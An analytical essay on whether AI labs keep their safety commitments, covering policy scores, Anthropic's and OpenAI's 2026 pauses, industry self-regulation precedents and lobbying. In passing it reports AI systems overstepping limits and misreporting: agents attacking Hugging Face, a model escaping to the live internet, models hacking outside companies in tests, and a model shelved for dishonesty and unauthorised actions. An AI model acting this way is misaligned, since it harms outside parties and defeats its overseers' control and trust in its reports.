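The critics are right that an honest slowdown and a cartel could look similar from outside, since in both the largest companies agree to sell less. An antitrust waiver could reduce the risk of collusion if it expired on a fixed date, excluded any discussion of prices or customers, left smaller companies free to compete, and let a government official attend the meetings and publish the result. These conditions would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for collusion, though they wouldn't show that a slowdown was necessary.

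Congress has been considering a much smaller measure, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. The proposal has gone into the annual defence bill, according to a single unnamed source in the Bloomberg report. As described, it would have protected a warning about the July message boards, but not an agreement to delay the next training run.

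Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because labs that slow down to comply with a legal limit aren't making a deal with one another. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit. Amodei's November essay outlined legislation with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

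## Do labs keep their own rules when it costs them?

Until a law requires such a wait, only a lab's own rules can. How far to trust those rules depends on how much they demand, whether the lab follows them under normal conditions, and whether it still follows them when that means losing money or a lead over a rival. A lab can keep every promise by promising very little, so nobody can judge a clean compliance record without reading the rules.

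### How much the rules demand

SaferAI, the French non-profit that models cyber risks, has graded the companies' safety policies in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers published a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores.

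Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Part of the policy | What the criteria look for | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Ways to classify known risks, discover unknown ones and trace how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
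| Judging risks | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable signs that the lab is near it | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Safeguards named in advance, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Clear decision-makers, audit, board oversight and openness | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

A lab could fairly object to the standard, because aviation had decades of crashes to learn from and AI companies have had only a few years. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may explain much of the low scoring. The gap shown in the last column is harder to excuse, because a company could triple the median score by making only promises that at least one rival had already made. The gap is widest in governance, where labs could improve without new science. For example, the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, though a lab could appoint one right away.

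Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, a category that would have included the agents' message boards of July 2026. Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important steps, including pausing development, and a rule worded that way is hard to break. The scores date from December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it replaced two months later.

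The AI Safety Index grades companies on test results, safety research and answers to a questionnaire, as well as on their policies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), campaigns to stop the race to build AI far more capable than people, but outside experts assign the grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers whether it has a credible plan for keeping control of AI far more capable than people.

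The main objection to these scores is that they measure what labs write rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, and also note that they recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A lab may ignore an excellent policy when it is busy, and a small lab with a thin policy may still test its models carefully. The objection is valid, but written commitments still matter. Without them, nobody outside the lab can tell whether it has broken a commitment, and employees who want to object have no written rule to cite.

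### Following the rules in ordinary times

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored the sixteen signatories on what each had publicly disclosed doing. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

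A zero here means that a company had shown no evidence of action, possibly because it had taken none. Labs have reasons to keep quiet about security, so the score probably understates what they do. It also shows how little a pledge achieves when nobody has to report on it. Three years after the promise, it would be hard for the public, or even for most signatories themselves, to prove whether they had kept it.

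Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy is unusual because the company looked for its own breaches and published them. It reported four. Two were the late round of tests and the weak methods for drawing out a model's ability. In the third, staff replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy but did not update the policy. In the fourth, tests in one subject were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

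That judgement is plausible, and a company trying to hide breaches is unlikely to have disclosed that it was three days late. The remedies are more informative. Anthropic changed its conduct in response to one shortfall, by starting to track the gaps in its testing methods, but it dealt with the other three largely by changing or clarifying the policy. One of its two lessons was that its policies needed more flexibility. The changes may all have been sensible, but if a lab responds to most breaches by rewording the rule, it will look compliant whatever it does.

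Self-reporting is also limited because companies decide what to disclose. Amodei admitted this in his September essay, writing of Anthropic's long public reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May. The four-month delay may not have broken any of Google's rules, but an outsider counting incidents from company reports that summer would have missed this one.

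### The promise to pause

Anthropic could have avoided each of its four shortfalls with little sacrifice. But keeping a promise to stop developing a model until the safeguards are ready could make a company lose its place at the front of the industry. Anthropic's policy contained such a promise from 2023 until version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

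Anthropic argues that if one cautious lab stops while less careful rivals carry on, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development. The cautious lab also loses the advanced models it needs for safety research and some of its influence over customers and governments. On this view, a lone pause could leave the world less safe, and promising one is a mistake that the company should correct before it has to keep the promise.

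A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used a numerical example to argue against a lab stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic believes rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, even though continuing carries a 20% risk of a bad one.

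The arithmetic is correct, but each lab supplies its own figures. If OpenAI also believes it is the safer lab, the same reasoning leads it to the same conclusion, and at least one of the two is wrong. The comparison also leaves out the option of both stopping. Before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies measuring their risk against their competitors' could all weaken their standards together, each citing the others as justification.

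Critics also argue that a commitment to pause matters mainly when rivals are close and stopping would hurt the company, because a company doesn't need a rule to make it do what is easy. Cancelling the commitment in that case, they say, removes most of its purpose.

Anthropic replies that it made the change openly, before its models reached the higher levels, and that the old policy had achieved a good deal. The company says the rule pushed it to build better filters against requests about weapons, and that the safeguards it activated in May 2025 proved affordable. This is some evidence that the rule worked while the cost was moderate. Anthropic also admitted that it might be unable to meet the higher levels' requirements alone, and it was better to say so early than to wait until it broke its promise.

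In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. That was never in doubt, but pausing is now optional rather than required, so carrying on can no longer breach the company's rules.

### What Anthropic activated in November

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. On the eve of its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Financial Times reported this, and the Swedish site Techkoll relayed it in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Techkoll article is weak evidence, because an AI system wrote it from the newspaper's headline and opening lines, with a human reviewer. It also cites CASRAI, an organisation concerned with research administration, on a change in Anthropic's filing with the American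 stock market regulator. The filing had said that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, but by 10 November the wording was "has met".

The activated part was therefore almost certainly the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic had redefined twice that year. This is supported by an outside group, METR, whose researchers had been working inside the company. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The policy uses a slightly different baseline, the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much.

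Crossing this threshold mainly triggers an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. It does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic has promised that the reviewers will see the report with few or no redactions and will publicly examine its reasoning and decisions. METR's estimate, which covers the pace of development, is narrower than such a review. Techkoll names no reviewer, so it is unclear whether anyone had begun the required review by the time the shares started trading.

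The old policy would have required more. Since March 2025 it had included a similar threshold, for AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and had required stronger safeguards at that point than any Anthropic had yet put in place. If the old policy had still applied in November, Anthropic would probably have had to define those safeguards and put them in place, or pause. The February rewrite removed an obligation that was about to take effect, although nobody has shown that Anthropic knew how soon.

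FLI responded on 18 November with a statement condemning what it called a reckless race towards AI that can build itself. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's account of private conversations. The filing is stronger evidence, because a company that misleads investors in a filing risks being sued.

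### What Anthropic delayed

Eleven days after the debut, Amodei announced a delay, but reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. A summary in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a postponed release. HuffPost Greece reported a postponed release at the start of its article and postponed training at the end.

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, so the product was still months from reaching customers. Separately, Anthropic delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also delayed the full internal use of one model,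 according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Amodei denied that any incident had caused the training delay. The company moved dozens of people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring, and planned to move well over 100 in total. It set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights. It also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is to its credit but suggests that its earlier security was poor.

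Commenters under StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter answered that a fake pause would be such an obvious deception that some employee would expose it. The risk of exposure is a reasonable check on an outright lie, but a weak one if the schedule was always flexible.

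Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a critic of the company, contains better evidence on both sides. Anthropic had already said in its 26 October filing for investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The critic concludes that Anthropic did delay something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The filing's date also shows that the delay was not a response to METR's November findings, and that Anthropic decided on it before telling investors it had met the threshold, though it may have expected to meet it.

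The critic objects that Anthropic alone will decide when its work is good enough. The old promise would have tied a pause to a written standard instead. Amodei did say that he would extend this pause if the work was not far enough along by January. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the debut, and BusinessToday noted that smaller-scale research continued throughout the delay.

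Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the news, according to WPXI, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the essay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an immediate pause. On his view, six weeks could be a real sacrifice for a company and still do little to reduce the danger.

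### The 14-day rule

Amodei also announced in the essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has approved the model for internal use. He presents the rule as an experiment, says the wait may grow longer, and recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

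A 14-day wait sets research back by much less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the new model would make them 20% faster. In two weeks they would do two weeks' work with the old model instead of 2.4 weeks' work with the new one, and they could make up the difference in about two and a half days once they had the new model. On the same assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back by 10 to 15 days. The setback grows as models become more useful in research, so the rule will matter more over time.

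The main benefit of the two-week delay so far is that it gives staff time to find any hidden fault in a new model before the model starts shaping its successor. This benefit depends on where Anthropic draws the line between safety research and capability research, and much work is both. For example, a better tool for reading a model's internal reasoning could help staff both catch deception and train a stronger model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws that line for itself.

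### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI stopped more work in 2026 than Anthropic did, and usually after something had gone wrong.

| What the lab held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release (August) | Two weeks | Stricter security requirements |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A model in training reached the live internet |
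| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled | Less honest than its predecessor, and acted without permission |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic: general release of some frontier models (announced in November) | Until detection of misuse improves | Risk of misuse |

The figure of 11 days comes from OpenAI, and none of the outside organisations it later let in has the job of checking such claims. The pause was expensive, because computing power and researchers cost money even when idle. It was also hard to avoid, because OpenAI's isolation had just failed for the second time in three months and another escape could bring lawsuits or a hostile law. The September pause therefore shows that OpenAI will stop to repair something obviously broken, but it is weaker evidence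 of what the company would do if the danger were disputed and a rival were about to launch.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive. As far as the public knew, the model had not broken out of anything, yet OpenAI gave up a planned launch over behavioural faults that no threshold in its framework covered. KTVU reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. If so, people inside the lab were able to stop a product, an ability that no published score measures.

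Commercial interest partly explains the cancellation, because customers who hand long tasks to an agent will not want one that misreports what it has done. The delay was also short. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the cancellation became public, according to a 17 November Techkoll headline.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a fair description of Anthropic's record that fits OpenAI's too. Sometimes the company does the right thing at a real near-term cost and sometimes it doesn't, and at other times circumstances force its hand in ways outsiders can't easily see. Amodei himself wrote in the November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

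### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to govern themselves, and two American cases turned out very differently.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared harsh new laws, and by the end of the decade their American trade association had adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. Members had to sign up to the principles, but in the years that followed they did not need outside verification, and the association did not punish those who fell short.

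In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care using the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the government. Members improved no faster than other chemical firms, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without penalties attracts companies that want a better reputation without doing the work to earn it.

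Later research by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, however, found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. The two results would be consistent if firms mostly acted on harms to themselves, since an explosion damages the firm's own plant while emissions affect the people living nearby.

Within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. Teams that included staff from other companies regularly inspected and graded each plant. INPO kept the reports from the public, but it revealed the grades at meetings of the chief executives, who could see which companies were putting the rest at risk. A bad grade could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

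Even so, INPO's peer pressure wasn't always enough without a regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. Reactors became much more reliable over the 1980s, but government rules tightened in the same years, so we can't tell from Rees's account how much of the improvement came from INPO.

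### Which of the two do AI labs resemble?

| Condition | Responsible Care, as King and Lenox studied it | INPO | AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders or peers inspect members | No | Yes, regularly and on site | A few evaluators at two labs, on agreed subjects |
| Laggards suffer for it | No formal penalty | Shame before peers, dearer insurance, a regulator's attention | Bad publicity, perhaps lost staff or customers |
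| Members compete with one another | Yes | Hardly | Fiercely |
| One member's accident endangers the rest | Somewhat | Yes | So far, only a little |
| Anyone can measure performance | Yes, for emissions | Yes | Poorly |

The largest difference between AI labs and the nuclear industry is competition. In the 1980s, an American electricity company usually had its region to itself and could recover many of its costs from customers. It could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a neighboring company, and its engineers could share what they had learned with other companies. If an AI lab stops work for six weeks, its rivals can use that time to catch up or move further ahead.

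The labs also depend less on each other's safety than the reactor operators did. The operators believed that another meltdown anywhere might close them all. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI launched its most capable model less than eight weeks later. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The attack increased the pressure on every lab to explain itself, but it did not stop business even at OpenAI, though a worse accident might quickly change that.

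Measurement has also got harder. An inspector could count a reactor's emergency shutdowns, and in both industries one year's figures were a fair guide to the next year's equipment. Anthropic found that its models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it. Before labs could shame their worst performer, as reactor operators did, they would have to agree on which lab was worst.

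Embedded evaluators bring the labs a step closer to INPO, because outsiders now see part of the work, but the labs still face no penalties. Comparing two industries can't establish which condition was decisive, though King and Lenox put the lack of penalties in their title.

The chemical firms' record also suggests that self-interest could explain most of the pauses of 2026. Most were over dangers such as stolen weights and escaped agents, which hurt the lab itself, much as an explosion hurts a plant's owner. Holding back a model that would mainly harm other people is a harder test. Anthropic's best claim to have passed it is Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skill, which the company kept from general release between February and June. Amodei said in October that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Tech Trenches reported. The estimate is his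 own, and Anthropic had a lead to give up. Since February, its policy has not promised to hold back a model in this way when a rival is level with it.

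## Can one team advise on safety and lobby?

A law could require a lab to hold back a dangerous model even when a rival is equally advanced. To write such a law, legislators need to know what the newest models can do, which safeguards work and how long testing takes. Most of the people who can tell them work for the labs the law would bind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same problem across the technology industry, where officials who know they lack expertise ask for it from companies with a stake in the outcome.

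The same person or team often advises on safety and lobbies, as with Anthropic's head of Responsible Scaling and OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. Even where the teams are separate, the lobbyists get their facts from the safety staff.

The main worry is regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. On this definition, lobbying that produces a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators wrote without industry influence.

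### The routes of influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy about how companies exert influence. These were among the routes that came up:

| Route | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Companies influence which harms officials discuss and what a normal rule looks like | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and trade associations | 13 |
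| Academia | Companies fund research or provide the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Managing information | Companies publicise favourable facts and withhold others | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to famous executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Politicians receive money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

One interviewee worried that announcements of frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect decided what regulators would consider. California's later requirement to publish such a policy fits that prediction, though legislators may simply have thought it was a good idea.

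The interviews are good evidence that experienced observers recognise these methods and can give examples, but weak evidence of which method works best. The first author showed interviewees a table of possible routes, which may have prompted some answers. The researchers found some participants through people they knew and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the interviews lack the lobbyists' own account. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had been captured.

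They mainly feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors, which is what politicians usually mean when they accuse a lab of regulatory capture.

The interviews also date from January and February 2024, so the low count for donations predates the industry's large election funds. One expert thought donations were not yet important but expected them to become so.

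### Bill text, testimony and hiring

Writing the first draft of a bill is one of the most direct ways to shape a law, because later negotiators tend to amend a text rather than start again. In autumn 2026 somebody leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said officials had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but also overridden some state AI safety laws.

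thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states. He also argued that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it wants, even if it calls the text a basis for discussion. Cimino accepted that the draft could be better, and promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators. That exchange is an argument for publishing such drafts from the start, since critics found faults within days that the company partly accepted.

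Testimony can mix advice and advocacy so closely that listeners can't separate them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. The witnesses gave Congress useful expertise along with points that suited the company.

Hiring former officials gives a company people who know how a legislature works and can get through to its members. Curi reported that OpenAI's three state policy hires of September 2026 had such backgrounds. Jessica Schumer was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Democrats in the US Senate. Caulder Harvill-Childs once worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, and Thomas MacLellan once worked for the National Governors Association.

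None of these moves is improper in itself, but officials who hope for such a job later may avoid offending a future employer. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024, but some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports more recent research that found cases of former policymakers advising or joining major AI companies. The researchers support binding rules for dealings between government and industry.

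### The case for combining the roles, and the case against

The people who apply a safety policy know things about it that nobody else does. Anthropic found that its early capability thresholds were ambiguous when it tried to apply them, and it redefined one of them repeatedly in 2026. A legislature without that experience might have written the 2023 wording into law. Companies also have a legitimate interest in rules that work, since a badly designed rule costs them money without making anybody safer.

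If safety staff stayed out of lobbying, the company would still lobby, but through people who know less about the dangers and may care less. A safety specialist who attends the meetings can object when a colleague wants to oppose a sensible bill. The specialist may also be able to cite a promise the company made to a senator in later arguments at work.

One argument against combining the two roles is that a team that lobbies may disclose selectively. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One concerned a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders during tests. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the claim back. A legislator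 who believed the letter might have concluded that better test settings would be enough and that the models' behaviour needed no new rules.

An adviser can also mislead without hiding anything. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, which would spare them new costs and force competitors to catch up. An adviser who helped design the company's practice may sincerely believe it is the best one. Pay adds to the problem, because an employee who holds shares can lose money if a bill delays a launch.

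A lab's advice is most useful on facts that others can check, such as how long a test takes or how often a filter fails. It deserves much less weight on how much risk the public should accept, because lab staff have no special authority on that question and a large stake in the answer. Putting advisers and lobbyists in separate departments would help only a little, since both would still answer to the same executives. Independent experts inside government would help more, because they could use a lab's information without trusting its conclusions.

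### What the labs said about two California bills

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. The company argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The two positions are consistent in principle, but Congress was not close to passing anything, so OpenAI was opposing the most serious American proposal at the time. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

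Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally supporting it, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). The company's defenders can say that the changes made the bill more workable, while critics can say that it weakened the bill and still withheld its support.

In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a narrower California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* says Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill openly. It also mentions reports that OpenAI had put legal pressure on the bill's supporters. OpenAI said its subpoena to one of them, Encode, concerned its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

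David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using exaggerated warnings to capture regulators and hurt startups. Amodei replied that SB 53 covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer for this bill, since a rule that exempts startups is unlikely to hurt them.

The same accusation is harder to dismiss when a safety rule would restrict a lab's competitors. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* criticised Anthropic for refusing to sign a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic cited the danger of cyber attacks and biological weapons. It was also lobbying for mandatory safety tests and for limits on distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's output. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic too, so its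 support for them is fairly credible. Limits on distillation would mainly protect companies whose models others want to copy, so outsiders have more reason to ask for independent evidence of the danger.

By 2026 OpenAI was pursuing what Chris Lehane calls "reverse federalism," in which large states adopt similar rules that together become a national standard without any action by Congress. Curi reported that OpenAI had already influenced the transparency laws in California and New York. Similar laws are easier for every lab to follow than fifty different ones. But the first state's wording matters more under this approach, because a weakness that a company gets into it may spread to the other states.

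### The election money

A super PAC is an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums to help or defeat candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support AI-friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

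OpenAI has distanced itself from the group, writing in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane was among those who advised on creating it. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, also placed him in the early conversations. OpenAI's statement may be literally true, since Brockman gave his own money. Yet Lehane, who is in charge of telling legislators what OpenAI thinks of their bills, helped set up a fund that could campaign against those legislators.

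On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a non-profit that advocates AI safety and has ties to three super PACs, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of those super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic's donation is more open than OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future, but it creates the same kind of conflict, because a company that will have to obey the rules is helping to choose who writes them.

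Some OpenAI employees have funded their president's opponents. Inc. (2026) reported that people who listed OpenAI as their employer had given about $220,000 directly to Wiener and two other candidates who favour regulation. Others gave to Guardrails Alliance, a safety group that had raised about $742,000 by the end of June. Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million, about a hundred times as much as Guardrails Alliance.

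The donors have got less for their money than they hoped. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin blame its troubles mainly on voters wanting regulation after the summer's incidents.

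### How much influence do staff have?

The super PAC Leading the Future also lost money because of OpenAI's own employees. Some staff kept pressing the company about the super PAC after Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees OpenAI's June statement in advance. At the end of September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told them he had no plans to give it a second $25 million. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quoted the phrase "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the employees with the change.

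Staff pressure very likely mattered, since Brockman announced his decision to the people who had complained. But by then the donation also looked like a poor investment, and another large donor, Ron Conway, reportedly regretted his own. The employees' success was also limited, because Brockman's first $25 million had already gone to the group and his decision did not change OpenAI's position on any bill.

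By contrast, Anthropic did not stop training better models despite internal calls to do so, reported in November 2026. The pretraining delay that Amodei announced at the end of that month was only temporary. Much of the difference is probably financial. An executive saves money by giving up a personal donation, while an open-ended halt would threaten the whole business.

Employees can still win when the stakes are higher if their objection is narrow and backed by evidence. OpenAI's researchers reportedly raised the concerns that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and give up a planned launch. They asked the company to fix one faulty product without disputing its right to build the next one.

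Staff have less influence over legislation. In 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading labs publicly supported SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Their letter did show legislators that the companies' lobbyists did not speak for everyone who worked there, which is useful when an industry claims consensus.

Resigning is the last way staff can put pressure on a lab, because they lose all the other ways when they leave. Jan Leike and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, both left OpenAI in May 2024. Krueger suggested that the company was sowing divisions internally, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI closed Miles Brundage's policy team that October, so these departures do not seem to have strengthened safety staff's position.

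Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quoted his charge that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* reported that Hubinger credited the company with real effort but wrote that it had no plan so far for aligning superintelligence.

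Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Within days of the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Despite the suggestive timing, there is no sign that Coxon's departure prompted the essay, and Amodei had already signed the employees' letter on pacing in July.

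Resignations seem to work mainly by informing the public. Someone who resigns can say what a company's lobbyist won't, and Hubinger's reply might never have appeared if Coxon had stayed. But the company loses a critic, and the remaining staff may see that the objection changed nothing.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Outside pressure peaked on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, published the MisAnthropic Statement. Its central claim is that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its commitments and promoting rules that suit it.

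Exame's list of signatories includes Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Nate Soares, who wants to halt the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint, but they may object to different things, so it doesn't prove the claim is true. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor.

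CAIS backed the charge about rules by listing bills it says Anthropic resisted, including SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. It also alleged that Anthropic privately argued for federal rules to override state ones. The leaked draft bill partly supports that allegation, although Cimino says the company wants to override state law only in return for a strong federal standard. The word "resisted" also leaves out Anthropic's later view that SB 1047 was probably worth having. CAIS is not neutral on that bill, because its political arm co-sponsored it.

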